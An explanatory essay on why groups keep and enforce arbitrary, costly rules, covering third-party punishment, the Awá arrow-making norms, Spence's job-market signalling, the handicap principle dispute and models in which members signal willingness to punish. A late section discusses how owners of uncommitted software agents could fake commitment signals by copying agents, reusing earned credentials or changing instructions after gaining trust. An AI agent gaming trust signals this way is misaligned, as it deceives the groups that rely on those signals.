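# How arbitrary and costly group rules reveal who will enforce norms, and what this means for cooperation among agents

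## Norms, enforcers and rules that seem to have no point

A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, which a group's members enforce with sanctions ranging from frowns and gossip to exclusion and physical punishment. Some norms are obviously useful. A ban on theft protects property, and a duty to share food keeps unlucky hunters alive. Others, such as dress codes, food taboos and table manners, protect nobody directly, yet groups enforce them too, sometimes harshly. One family of explanations holds that members learn from how people behave over these trivial matters who would also act against a serious violation, and so how far they can rely on the group.

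Bystanders do much of the sanctioning in human groups. In third-party punishment, someone punishes a violator whose violation did not harm them. A group member who will do this is called a punisher, or enforcer. Bystanders matter because a victim alone is often too weak to deter anyone. In *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) lists shared norms and third-party punishment among the things other primates lack.

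### What punishing costs

A public-goods game, the standard model of a shared project, shows the difficulty. Ten people may each pay 5 into a common fund. Each contribution produces 20, which is split equally among all ten, so everyone gets 2 from it, including the contributor. If everyone pays, each person ends with 20 − 5 = 15. A member who holds back while the other nine pay ends with 18. A member always gains 3 by holding back, whatever the others do, so people who care only about their own payoff contribute nothing and all end with 0.

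Now suppose members can punish, and each punisher spends 0.5 to take 1 from anyone who held back. Four punishers are enough to make holding back a net loss, since it gains 3 and loses 4. If one member holds back anyway, a contributor who punishes ends with 12.5, and a contributor who doesn't ends with 13. The second contributor benefits from the punishment without spending anything on it, which is called second-order free-riding. If enough members do the same, fewer than four punishers remain and the contributions stop as well. The anthropologists Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out in *Why People Punish Defectors* that punishing the non-punishers only recreates the problem, because somebody has to bear the cost of that punishment too.

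In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, the economists Bowles and Gintis explore the hypothesis that many people are disposed to punish those who break group-beneficial norms, even at a loss to themselves. This leaves open why anyone would spend effort enforcing norms that don't benefit the group.

### Why members care how many others will punish

In the game above, a group with two punishers and a group with nine have the same rule and the same project, but the project fails in the first group and succeeds in the second. A member deciding whether to contribute, or whether to stay at all, needs to know which kind of group they are in, but nothing visibly identifies the punishers.

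*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives a simple model of the decision to stay in a group or leave. When a serious rule is at stake, a potential victim gains R if the bystander is a punisher, because the would-be violator then complies, and loses R otherwise. If a share θ of the group are punishers, the victim's expected gain is (2θ − 1)R, before subtracting anything the victim gives up by being a punisher too. That is a gain of 0.2R when 60 per cent are punishers and a loss of 0.2R when 40 per cent are. If life outside the group is worth zero, staying is worthwhile only when more than half of the bystanders punish. The threshold is one half because the model sets the gain and the loss equal. Other payoffs would move it, but some threshold exists wherever protection depends on bystanders.

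An earlier model explains why a bystander might punish in order to influence what others believe. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) asked whether a legal order could exist without a state, police or other central enforcer. They imagined two buyers who deal separately with one seller, who can sometimes save money by delivering less than a buyer thinks was promised. The buyers can punish the seller only by boycott, and deterring the seller requires both to threaten to stay away for a period. So each buyer must sometimes give up a profitable purchase because the seller wronged the other.

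Each buyer judges by private standards what counts as cheating, so neither can tell when the other has a grievance worth acting on. Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution, such as village elders, a merchants' guild or a court, that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. The institution needs no power to enforce anything. They call its system of reasoning a common logic.

The second obstacle is that a buyer who boycotts loses one period's trade. Neither buyer knows whether the other still finds the common logic worth defending. If one of them lets a publicly recognised wrong pass, the other buyer and the seller both conclude that this buyer has given up on the system, and the seller has nothing more to fear. Boycotting preserves the expectation of future boycotts, which is worth the lost trade when the common logic condemns enough of the acts that the buyer privately resents.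 This threshold is lower for buyers who are patient or who would often be cheated without protection.

Hadfield and Weingast show that such an order can sustain itself, but they do not address how one would start. Their model also avoids the worst of second-order free-riding because it has only two buyers, so each is indispensable and everyone notices an absence. In a group of a hundred, one member's failure to help enforce a rule changes little. Deterrence creates a further difficulty in any group where it works, because serious violations become rare and members have few chances to see who would respond to one.

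### Important rules, silly rules and the Awá arrows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide rules into important ones and silly ones. A rule is important if one agent directly benefits when another follows it. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit lowers other people's risk of a crash. Following a silly rule gives no other agent a direct material benefit. If someone goes bareheaded where custom demands a head covering, onlookers may take offence and may punish that person, but they are materially no worse off. "Silly" describes only this lack of direct benefit, and the rule may mean a great deal to the people who keep it.

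The main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers of the Brazilian Amazon, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. Each arrow is 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, matched to its owner's height, and is buried with him. Men use only dark feathers, because brightly coloured ones belong to the world of spirits and ancestors and to the headbands and bracelets that women make for religious rituals. Men smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, then either keep the finished arrows warm in smoke or bundle them and store them in the rafters. They also make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun.

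Smoking the shaft may well make it harder and straighter, but it is difficult to see what smoking does for the feathers, or why a cold arrow should fly worse than a warm one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider these habits norms because of how the others treat the one man who works differently. His arrows are 2.3 metres long and have bright feathers. The others mock him, he alone does not socialise with the rest of the village, and the ethnographers describe his arrows as another sign that he is losing his "Awá-ness".

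The case is good evidence that the Awá classify arrows as proper and improper, but weaker evidence about what the classification does, because there is only one deviant and he may have been an outsider before he made odd arrows. *Ontology of the self and material culture* (Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal, 2010), based on fieldwork between 2005 and 2009, concludes that neither function nor symbolism alone could explain the practice, and that making and using arrows is part of what it is to be an Awá man. It does not interpret the practice as a way of finding out who enforces rules.

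Rules are harder to sort into the two classes than the definitions suggest, and a rule can change class. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* reports an example from a talk Hadfield gave in September 2020. A year earlier, walking outdoors in a face mask would have broken an unspoken and apparently pointless rule against covering one's face in public. By the time of the talk, during the COVID-19 pandemic, wearing a mask was not silly at all. An outsider who sees only that people enforce a rule cannot tell whether anyone's welfare depends on it.

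### Explanations that need no information about enforcers

Punishing a thief takes effort, but the punisher gets to live in a group with less theft. Mocking a man whose feathers break a rule also takes effort and risks a quarrel, but it doesn't make the mocker safer or better fed. Following the rule takes time too. Several explanations of why such rules last don't depend on what members learn about one another as enforcers.

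Punishment can hold almost any behaviour in place. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The later model by Henrich and Boyd shows why. In it, a member's gain from complying is the punishment avoided minus the cost of complying. The benefit of the public good doesn't affect this gain, because those who hold back receive it too, and the model ignores the small share that returns to the contributor. If the ten players above had to pay 5 each for nothing, six punishers would be needed instead of four. With nine punishers, everybody would pay and end at −5, whereas a useful rule would have left them at 15.

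That still leaves the question of who keeps punishing. Henrich and Boyd's answer is conformity. People in their model learn partly by copying the successful and partly by copying the majority, with a weight α on the majority. Without punishment, copying the majority can preserve cooperation only if α is above one half, which they think far too high, since no new practice could then spread. Punishment needs much less help. Once nearly everyone complies and punishes, violations happen only by mistake, so punishers seldom have to pay and second-order free-riders are hardly better off than they are. If mistakes occur at a rate e, punishing costs φ and being punished costs ρ, then the weight needed to keep punishers common is

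α = eφ / (ρ(1 − e) + 2eφ).

With the costs used above (φ = 0.5, ρ = 1) and one mistake in twenty, this comes to 0.025, so a very slight preference for doing what most people do is enough.

This explains how a pointless rule can survive once it is common, but not why groups should have many such rules. Henrich and Boyd expect groups with stable cooperation to do better and their norms to spread to other groups. The same process ought to work against rules that burden a group without helping it, unless those rules have some less obvious benefit.

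Silly rules may also serve as group markers. A visible custom lets people recognise others who share their expectations, which makes it easier to deal with strangers. The remark about lost "Awá-ness" fits this reading well. But a sign of membership does not necessarily show whether the wearer would step in when someone cheats a neighbour. It is also unclear why members should punish a person who fails to display the marker when they could treat that person as a foreigner.

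Pointless rules may also come along with useful ones when people copy customs they do not understand. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, cite research on the bow makers of the Hadza, whose bows provide most of the meat in their diet. Expert makers did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most of those interviewed justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". The safest course for such a maker is to copy the whole recipe, including any useless steps. The smoked feathers of the Awá could have such a history. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, link copying to the fact that genetically similar people in similar environments behave in strikingly different ways because they have acquired different beliefs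 and values. However, some food taboos may have protected people from disease long before anyone knew why, so a rule that looks silly may be an important one whose benefit nobody has found yet.

Leibo and colleagues go further, with a theory in which people do not weigh costs and benefits at all. Instead, people complete a pattern, much as a language model continues a text, by answering the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A convention is behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, so changing enough of the precedents someone remembers changes that person's behaviour. Sanctioning is also conventional in this sense, and a norm exists where a pattern of approval and disapproval has become conventional among people who are mostly strangers to one another. Since precedents can form around almost any behaviour, norms can too.

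On this view, a bystander mocks bright feathers because that is what people here do when they see them, and each instance adds to the precedent for the next. The theory accounts well for the variety of norms and for people's inability to give reasons for them. Its weakness is that the mechanism puts little constraint on what norms contain, as Leibo and colleagues say, so it gives little reason to expect more silly rules in one group than in another, or to expect a group to fare better for having such rules.

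### Four ways in which silly rules could be informative

In explanations based on information, these rules serve a purpose through four distinct mechanisms. The first is costly signaling, in which keeping or enforcing a burdensome rule is worthwhile for a committed punisher but not for a shirker, so observers can tell them apart. The second is an entry screen, which keeps free-riders out by setting a requirement that only people who mean to contribute find worth meeting. The third is extra observation, because trivial rules create many more occasions when a bystander either acts or looks away, which sharpens members' estimates of how many others punish. The fourth is extra practice for learners, who encounter more violations and so have more chances to work out what the group punishes and how to punish it.

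These mechanisms require different kinds of rules. Signals and entry screens work only if the rule is a burden that the wrong kind of member won't accept. For observation, that burden is wasted, so the easier the rule is to follow, the better. Practice requires people to break the rule occasionally, whereas an entry screen can finish before a newcomer encounters any violation. A year-long initiation could therefore be a signal or a screen. A rule about which hand holds the fork is too easy to follow to be either, so if it informs anyone, it does so by supplying observations or practice.

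## When a costly act is honest evidence about the one who performs it

A newcomer who completes a year-long initiation has shown that they were willing to give up a year. This is evidence of commitment to the group only if a less committed newcomer would have refused. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition for employers hiring strangers, and biologists later argued over a version of it for animal displays.

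### Spence's job applicants

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be before hiring, and may not find out until some time after. Asking applicants would not help, because they would all say they are productive, so the employer has to go by visible characteristics. Spence calls these characteristics indices if applicants cannot change them, as with age, and signals if applicants can change them at a cost, as with education. The cost includes time and mental strain as well as money.

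In his example, one group of applicants produces 1 and the other produces 2. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2, and education makes nobody more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants choose either none or exactly y*, since any other amount costs more without raising the wage. The less productive applicants would pay y* to raise their wage by 1, so they get no education if y* is above 1. The more productive would pay only y*/2 for the same raise, so they get the education if y* is below 2.

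When y* is 1.5, a less productive applicant does not study and ends with 1, rather than the 0.5 left after studying. A more productive applicant studies and ends with 1.25, rather than 1. The employer later finds that every educated worker produces 2 and every other worker produces 1, so it has no reason to change the pay scale. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types act differently, so observers can tell them apart.

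Any requirement between 1 and 2 has this effect, and the model gives no reason to expect the lowest. An employer who demands 1.9 learns no more than one who demands 1.1, though the applicants who meet it pay much more. Spence points out that all applicants can be worse off with signalling than without it. If the two groups are equally large and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Under separation, the less productive get 1 and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for the signal. Even so, no applicant gains by being the first to stop signalling.

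### The separating condition

The same reasoning applies to any act that observers might reward with their trust. Let B be what a person gains from that trust and C what the act costs. Write H for the type that observers are looking for and L for the other type. The act separates them when H gains by performing it and L would lose:

B_H > C_H and B_L < C_L.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, distinguish two simple cases. In one, both types gain the same from trust but pay different costs, so the condition becomes

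C_H < B < C_L.

Spence's applicants are of this kind. The benefit is the extra wage of 1, and the costs are y*/2 and y*. In the other case both types pay the same cost but gain different amounts:

B_L < C < B_H.

The second case fits commitment to a group better. A day's fast makes a loyal member and a disloyal one about equally hungry, but the loyal one gains more from the trust that follows. Someone who means to stay for decades can expect decades of help, credit and protection, while someone who will leave at the first better offer can expect much less. Wojtowicz and DeDeo likewise suggest that such a signal can reveal that a person will want the relationship to last.

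Suppose a ritual costs 5, and a committed member expects the group's trust to be worth 8 while an uncommitted member expects it to be worth 3. The committed member gains 8 − 5 = 3 by performing the ritual, and the uncommitted member would lose 2. Anyone who performs it is therefore committed, and the same would be true at any cost between 3 and 8.

This depends on the group already trusting those who perform the ritual. If nobody trusts them, performing it costs 5 and brings nothing, so nobody does it and nobody discovers that it would have worked. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because all types behave alike.

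The example also assumes that trust is worth more to committed members. A thief who plans to empty the common store and disappear might expect to gain 20 from a week of trust, and would therefore accept a ritual that costs 5. A costlier ritual wouldn't help, because any cost high enough to deter the thief would also deter the member who expects 8. So the second case works where the benefits of trust build up slowly. A group that gives newcomers access to the store on the first day needs some other protection.

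### Many small acts in place of one large one

Most silly rules are much less costly to follow than an initiation. Suppose the group replaces the ritual with 100 small observances that cost 0.05 each. If members must keep all 100 to earn trust, the total cost is still 5, which is worthwhile for committed members but not for uncommitted ones. If keeping 40 is enough, the total cost is only 2, and an uncommitted member gains a net 1 by keeping them. To distinguish committed members from uncommitted ones, the group must require between 60 and 160 observances.

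In practice trust tends to grow as observances accumulate. If each one earns a hundredth of the full amount, it brings a committed member 0.08 and an uncommitted member 0.03, at a cost of 0.05. Each small act then separates the types by itself. Trouble comes when trust runs ahead of the acts. If a member has earned half of the full trust after 20 observances, an uncommitted one can pay 1, collect 1.5 and stop. Let f(k) be the share of full trust earned after k observances. The uncommitted have no reason to begin if 3f(k) is less than 0.05k at every stage, or

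f(k) < k/60.

In this example, then, the group must give less than half of its trust by the thirtieth observance.

Withholding all trust until the end also has a drawback. If a member's commitment fades after the fiftieth observance, the remaining 50 will cost 2.5 in total and finishing will still bring 3, so the member finishes. The completed series is then evidence of an attitude that has since changed. Observances that never end avoid this problem if trust lapses when a member stops.

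The total cost can also fall without anyone noticing. If members know which half of the observances nobody will see, they can skip that half. Keeping up appearances then costs only 2.5, which is low enough for uncommitted members to bear. Habit also lowers the cost, since a table manner that takes a newcomer some attention for a few weeks takes almost none after that.

### How the signal fails

With benefits of 8 and 3, the price of the ritual decides who performs it:

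| Cost of the ritual | Committed member's net gain | Uncommitted member's net gain | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | Everyone |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | Only the committed |
| 9 | −1 | −6 | Nobody |

If both types face the same cost and expect the same benefit, performing the ritual can't show which type someone is, whatever the cost. Raising the cost only moves the group from everyone performing the ritual to nobody performing it.

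The first row is too simple, because observers will stop rewarding the ritual if they know that everyone performs it. Suppose a quarter of the members are committed, and trusting someone is worthwhile only if they are at least 50% likely to be committed. When everyone performs the ritual, each performer is only 25% likely to be committed, so observers trust nobody. The uncommitted then stop performing, which makes the ritual informative again. Observers go back to trusting those who perform it, and the uncommitted return.

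These pressures balance in a partly honest outcome, called a hybrid equilibrium, when observers trust two-thirds of those who perform the ritual and a third of the uncommitted members perform it. An uncommitted member then expects to gain 3 × 2/3 = 2 from performing, which equals the cost, so has no reason to prefer either choice. In a group of 100, the 25 committed members perform the ritual alongside 25 of the 75 uncommitted ones. Seeing someone perform it therefore raises the chance that they are committed from one in four to one in two.

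Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, asked how easily each outcome evolves. They used the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child may signal hunger to a parent who can give up some food. The food is worth a to a needy child and b to a healthy one. It costs the parent d, and the child bears a share k of that loss because the two are related. If signalling costs c, only needy children signal when

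b < c + kd < a,

which is again the case of equal costs and different benefits.

Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 versions of this game in which fully honest signalling was possible, and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions, very few starting populations led to honest signalling. In a second sample, with costs too low for full honesty, the hybrid evolved considerably more often. Because they drew the payoffs at random, these frequencies describe the range of possible games, not actual animals or human groups. Still, there is no reason to assume that a surviving ritual separates the types perfectly.

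### The dispute over the handicap principle

The biologist Amotz Zahavi studied a similar problem in peacocks. As *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) recounts, he proposed in 1975 that a peacock's train works as a test. The train makes survival harder, so a female can be sure that a male who has survived with a large one is of high quality. Zahavi later emphasized waste, arguing that an animal proves it has resources to spare by squandering some. His thesis that signals are honest because they are wasteful to produce is called the handicap principle.

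Early critics of Zahavi's handicap hypothesis objected that a choosy female's offspring inherit the burden along with the quality, and several mathematical models confirmed that the original version did not work. Richard Dawkins remarked that by this logic selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. In 1977 Zahavi added a second hypothesis, that males adjust their displays to their own condition.

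Most biologists came round after Alan Grafen published *Biological Signals as Handicaps* in 1990. In one of Grafen's examples, a male's fitness is

pʳ × qᵃ,

where p is the response he wins from females, r is a constant that sets how much this adds to his reproduction, q is his quality and a is the size of his display. The second factor is his chance of survival. Each further unit of display multiplies that chance by q, so a male with a quality of 0.9 loses a tenth of it and a male with a quality of 0.5 loses half. Better males therefore display more, and females can infer quality from the display. Grafen concluded that honesty requires waste and that Zahavi had been right.

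Penn and Számadó accept that the model works but reject this conclusion. In the model, a male increases his display until the mating success he would gain from a little more would only equal what he would lose through lower survival. That is an efficient investment, and selection favours it even though it lowers his survival. A low-quality male is deterred from copying a high-quality male's display by a loss that he would suffer only if he signalled dishonestly. They add that the model closely resembles Spence's, although Grafen had described the two as fundamentally different.

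Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, turned this criticism into a general proof. A signaller of quality q asks for an amount z of something that a receiver controls, and the receiver does best by giving ẑ to a signaller of that quality. The signaller gets a benefit B(z), plus a term T for whatever else the signal costs or brings. Honesty is stable if T has the form

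T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …,

where ε is positive and the primes mark the first and second derivatives of B. Adding B(z) cancels the terms in B′ and B″, so close to ẑ the signaller's total is

B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)².

The signaller does best by asking for ẑ, and loses ε(z − ẑ)² by exaggerating. D(q) is what honest signalling costs or gains the signaller, and it may be zero. It does not depend on what the signaller asks for, so it cannot affect the choice. Where survival and reproduction are multiplied together, as in Grafen's example, the terms are less independent, but honest signals that cost nothing are still possible. Grafen found only costly ones because he also assumed that cost rises with the size of the display and that the worst males do not display and bear no cost. Honesty does not require those assumptions, though they may be realistic.

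With two types the point is easy to see. Suppose trust is worth 4 to everyone, and a long recitation costs nothing to people who grew up with it and 6 to anyone who has to learn it. The recitation separates the two although those who perform it pay nothing. (It shows upbringing, of course, and commitment only so far as the two go together.)

An act can be honest evidence at no cost to the committed only if its cost differs between them and the uncommitted. If it costs everyone the same and the uncommitted would gain anything from being trusted, the cost must exceed their gain, and the committed must bear it too. In the ritual example, that cost is more than 3. Zahavi's critics are right that bearing a cost proves nothing by itself, but a group that relies on an act with equal costs cannot do without it. Any cost beyond the minimum needed to separate the two types is wasted and adds no information.

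Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two accounts against each other in an experiment with 196 students in Budapest. They assigned some players to be signallers, half of them "high quality" and half "low quality". Each signaller sent a stronger or a weaker sign to a receiver, who then gave or refused them a prize worth 1,200 forints to both types. Receivers earned the same amount for giving the prize to a high-quality player as for refusing it to a low-quality one. Across nine treatments, the experimenters varied whether high-quality players paid for the stronger sign, used it free or received money for using it. Separately, they varied how much more the stronger sign cost than the weaker one.

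When the stronger sign cost high-quality players 200 more than the weaker one and low-quality players 1,500 more, 71 per cent of signals were honest. That share fell to 56 per cent when the stronger sign cost both types 1,500 more, and to 49 per cent when the two signs cost the same. The total cost to high-quality players made little difference. Sixty per cent of signals were honest when these players paid for the sign, 57 per cent when it was free and 59 per cent when they earned money by using it.

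The results count against the idea that an outright loss makes signals honest. But even the players who earned money would have earned 200 more with the weaker sign, so the experiment does not show honesty without any sacrifice. Both types also stood to win the same prize, so the experiment tested differences in costs but not differences in benefits, which matter most for commitment. Only about 65 per cent of high-quality players were using the stronger sign by the last rounds, so separation between the types was far from complete.

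*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) proposes replacing the handicap principle with signalling trade-off theory. A trade-off exists when increasing one thing means decreasing another, as when an animal that spends energy on feathers has less for fighting disease. Signals are honest when individuals in different condition face different trade-offs, so that the same investment brings a strong individual more than a weak one. When the trade-offs are the same, strong and weak individuals send the same signal and deception is common. A harmless butterfly can copy the wings of a poisonous one if the pattern is equally easy for both to produce. An animal close to death may also exaggerate, since it has little future to protect.

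In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, Zachar's test is to ask what a particular individual would have to give up to fake the signal. For two types, this test reduces to the inequalities above. The theory changes more for biologists, who have spent years measuring what honest animals give up, than for economists, who have used Spence's condition since the 1970s.

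Defenders of the older view mostly defend a weaker version of it. Biernaskie and colleagues argued in 2014 that the essential part of costly signalling theory is the potential cost of faking, so the theory also covers signals that cost honest individuals very little. Falk and colleagues (2025) apply the word "handicap" to any mechanism based on different costs or benefits. Defined this way, the principle survives, but without the claim that waste produces honesty. Számadó and colleagues think that keeping the name only prolongs the confusion.

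The field evidence is inconclusive. Begging calls handicap chicks much less than biologists once assumed, which counts against Zahavi's theory. Peacocks with longer trains also take off faster than those with shorter ones, but this is weaker evidence against it. A male in excellent condition may grow a long train and still fly well, just as rich people can have both bigger houses and bigger cars, so comparing different males does not show how much the train hinders any one of them.

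### What follows for group rules

Time and effort spent on a pointless rule are evidence of commitment only if the observer also has some idea of what an uncommitted person would have gained by making the same effort. Awá men put hours into their arrows, but the man whom the others mock makes even longer arrows, which can hardly take less work. If his neighbours learn anything about him from his arrows, it is probably not that he avoids the effort.

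Punishment makes the inference harder still. Suppose the group fines anyone who skips the ritual 4. Performing it now avoids the fine and earns trust, so an uncommitted member gains 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and takes part. With a fine of s, the ritual separates the types only if its cost lies between 3 + s and 8 + s. The more severely a group enforces a burdensome rule, the less anyone can learn from a member's compliance, unless the burden rises too. Withholding trust as a punishment doesn't have this effect, because the calculation already includes the value of trust.

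That is a problem for any explanation of obedience to silly rules as a costly signal, since such rules are interesting largely because groups punish people who break them. The problem does not arise in models where the signal is the act of enforcing, or in Laurence Iannaccone's theory of sacrifice, which concerns burdens that keep free-riders from joining.

### When effort becomes cheap

Technology can change how much effort a signal takes, and the signal's value as evidence may depend on that effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo discuss acts that people value because they take thought, such as a sincere apology. Working out exactly how one has hurt a friend takes effort, and making that effort suggests that the friendship matters. A language model can now write the apology in seconds. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher in which people rated an apology as less sincere, and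 were less willing to forgive, when its writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar did not have these effects.

AI can weaken a costly signal by removing the difference in cost between types or by making the act less costly for both. Suppose trust is worth 4 to everyone, and an act costs one type 2 and the other 6, so only the first type performs it. If AI lowers the second type's cost to 2, both types perform the act and observers can't tell them apart. Requiring more of the act doesn't help, because the costs stay equal however much is required. If AI instead halves both costs, to 1 and 3, both types perform the act when trust is worth 4, but only the first does when trust is worth between 1 and 3. Observers could also restore the original costs of 2 and 6 by requiring twice as much of the act.

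The first effect weakens signals of commitment less, because they never relied on differences in cost; the ritual was equally costly for everyone. If its cost is halved to 2.5, uncommitted people join too, but requiring two rituals excludes them again. Adding rituals works only while each one has a cost above zero. Losing a signal does not always harm the people involved, and whether it does depends largely on what replaces it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that signalling can be socially costly, as in Spence's example, where everyone would be better off without it.

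The analysis is about people and relies on a premise called "one person, one brain". Nobody can buy more attention, so people can't use an hour spent on one thing for something else. Software agents, programs that act on behalf of an owner, do not share this limit. What could still distinguish an agent that will keep dealing with a group and upholding its rules from one that won't?

The obvious way for an agent to signal commitment is to burn computing power, but this costs much the same whatever the agent's intentions, and very little if its owner has idle machines. It could work only as the ritual does, by costing more than the owner of an uncommitted agent expects to gain from the agent being trusted. Otherwise it mainly shows who has computing power to spare.

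Putting money at stake is more promising. Suppose an agent's owner deposits 10 and forfeits it if the agent is caught cheating, and half of all cheating is caught. Cheating then costs the owner 5 on average, enough to deter one who would gain 3 from it. An honest owner gets the deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. This comes close to an honest signal that costs almost nothing. But members must first trust whoever holds the deposit and decides what counts as cheating. A deposit against cheating also doesn't show whether an agent would punish others. To show that, the owner would have to forfeit the deposit when the agent ignores a violation, and ignoring a violation is probably harder to detect than cheating.

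A person who spends a day on a group's observances makes a serious sacrifice, because they cannot do other work that day. When a software agent does the same, its owner can start a second copy to do the other work, and loses only the price of running that copy. Forgone work is a real sacrifice for an agent only where something prevents copying, such as a scarce licence or a limit on machines.

Copying can also spread the cost of a signal. If one agent performs the ritual at a cost of 5 and a hundred copies use the credentials it earned, the cost is in effect 0.05 per copy. An uncommitted owner who gains 3 from each copy then gains 300 at a cost of 5. To prevent this, the group would have to impose the cost on every copy separately, or base its trust on something the owner cannot duplicate, such as the deposit.

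Copying helps observers in one respect. Copies with the same model and instructions are likely to behave alike, so good evidence about one is evidence about all of them, whereas two people who pass the same initiation may have different intentions. But the observer has to be able to check that the copies are the same, and an owner can change an agent's instructions after it has earned trust.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect costly proofs to matter most among strangers, before anyone has a reputation, and to become less necessary as partners build a record of past dealings. Among software agents, a bad record will deter cheating only if the owner cannot replace the agent with a copy under a new name.

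## Models in which group members signal that they will punish

Obeying a rule may show only that a person fears the fine for breaking it. Punishing someone else for breaking it seems more informative, since a bystander is usually free to do nothing.

### Punishing as a display of quality

In *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) asked why anyone would give something up to benefit a whole group. In their model, each of n members can give every other member a benefit g at a personal cost c. The giver gets nothing back directly, so selfish members would never do it.

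The model then adds a hidden trait called quality, which could be strength, skill or anything else that makes someone a valuable ally. A share p of the members are high quality. Providing the benefit reduces a high-quality member's payoff by c and a low-quality member's payoff by a larger amount, c′. Members first decide whether to provide it. Each then gives up a small amount of payoff to find out who provided it, and picks one ally. A high-quality ally is worth more to the person choosing, and a member gains s each time somebody picks them.

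Suppose only high-quality members provide the benefit and everyone picks an ally at random from among the providers. There are n choices and pn providers, so each provider gets 1/p allies on average and earns s/p. Only high-quality members find this worthwhile when

c < s/p < c′.

This is the separating condition for types with different costs, except that the reward now depends on how many other people earn it. Take a group of 40 in which each ally is worth s = 2, and providing the benefit costs high-quality members c = 4 and low-quality members c′ = 10. If ten members are high quality, each attracts four allies, worth 8, and gains 4 after the cost. A low-quality member who provided the benefit would lose 2. If 24 are high quality, each attracts fewer than two allies, which doesn't cover the cost. If only four are high quality, a provider attracts ten allies, worth 20, so low-quality members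 also gain by providing the benefit. With these numbers, the signal is honest only when between 20 and 50 per cent of members are high quality.

Punishment fits the model if strong members lose less by punishing than weak ones do. In the ten-player game described earlier, punishment had to take at least 3 from anyone who held back. If a strong member loses 4 by taking that much and a weak one loses 10, the calculation is the same as before. Only strong members punish, so everyone else learns whom to have as an ally.

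The benefit to the group, g, does not appear in the condition. It could be zero or negative, and Gintis and colleagues accept that people can also advertise strength by brawling, duelling or flouting norms. So the basic model does not explain why people would punish thieves rather than men with bright feathers on their arrows. Gintis and colleagues suggest several reasons why signals that benefit the group might still prevail. Someone who is generous to the group may also be generous to allies, groups with useful signals may outlast other groups, and useful acts may attract a larger audience. The last reason fits hunters who provide turtles for feasts, which drew about 175 people on average in one study, but Gintis and colleagues doubt that punishing free-riders draws such crowds.

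The model has a second stable outcome, in which nobody signals or watches. If high quality is inherited, the success of high-quality members makes them more common. This can push p above the range where signalling works, unless some of their children are low quality.

In this model, observers mostly learn that the punisher is strong. This helps them choose an ally, but a strong person may not want to help the next victim. A variant in which the cost is the same for everyone and high-quality members gain more from alliances comes closer to modeling a signal of commitment. Gintis and colleagues give its conditions, s > pc > s′, where s′ is the value of an alliance to a low-quality member, but do not develop it.

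### Punishing only when enough others will

One strong ally is not much help against a thief with several friends. Ethnographers report that people in small societies usually gossip first, find out whether others agree that someone deserves punishment, and then act together. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models this process.

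Eighteen people form a group that lasts 25 periods on average. The first period has three stages:

1. Members may pay q to signal that they are willing to punish.
2. Each member cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs c and produces b, which all 18 share equally.
3. Punishers may jointly take an amount p from each defector.

Later periods have no signalling stage. A punisher cooperates and punishes defectors only if at least a threshold number, τ, of others have signalled. Otherwise, the punisher defects and punishes no one. Non-punishers ignore signals and defect until they are punished, then cooperate for as long as the punishment continues.

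When m punishers act together, each loses k/mᵃ per defector. In the main calculations, a is 2, so a lone punisher would lose k, while four would lose k/16 each, or k/4 in total. The values of q, k and p are each 1.5c, and members defect by mistake a tenth of the time.

Suppose the threshold is 3 and b = 4c. If exactly four punishers are in the same group, they lose a little in the first period, when they have 14 non-punishers to punish. After that nearly everyone cooperates, and over 25 periods each punisher ends up about 54c better off. A punisher in a group with too few other punishers loses only the 1.5c spent on the signal. Signalling is therefore worthwhile if the chance of finding three other punishers is better than about one in 37.

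If groups form at random, rare punishers almost never find three others, so they die out. But people in foraging groups tend to be slightly related. Boyd and colleagues use a relatedness of 0.07, which means roughly that a rare punisher has a 7 per cent chance of sharing the strategy with any given group member. If these chances are independent, at least three of the other 17 will be punishers about 11 per cent of the time. That is well above one in 37, so punishers spread. When b is only 2c, the same success is worth about 11c, and an 11 per cent chance of it does not quite make up for the losses from failed signals. Boyd and colleagues likewise find that punishers with thresholds of one to three can spread from rarity when b = 4c but not when b = 2c.

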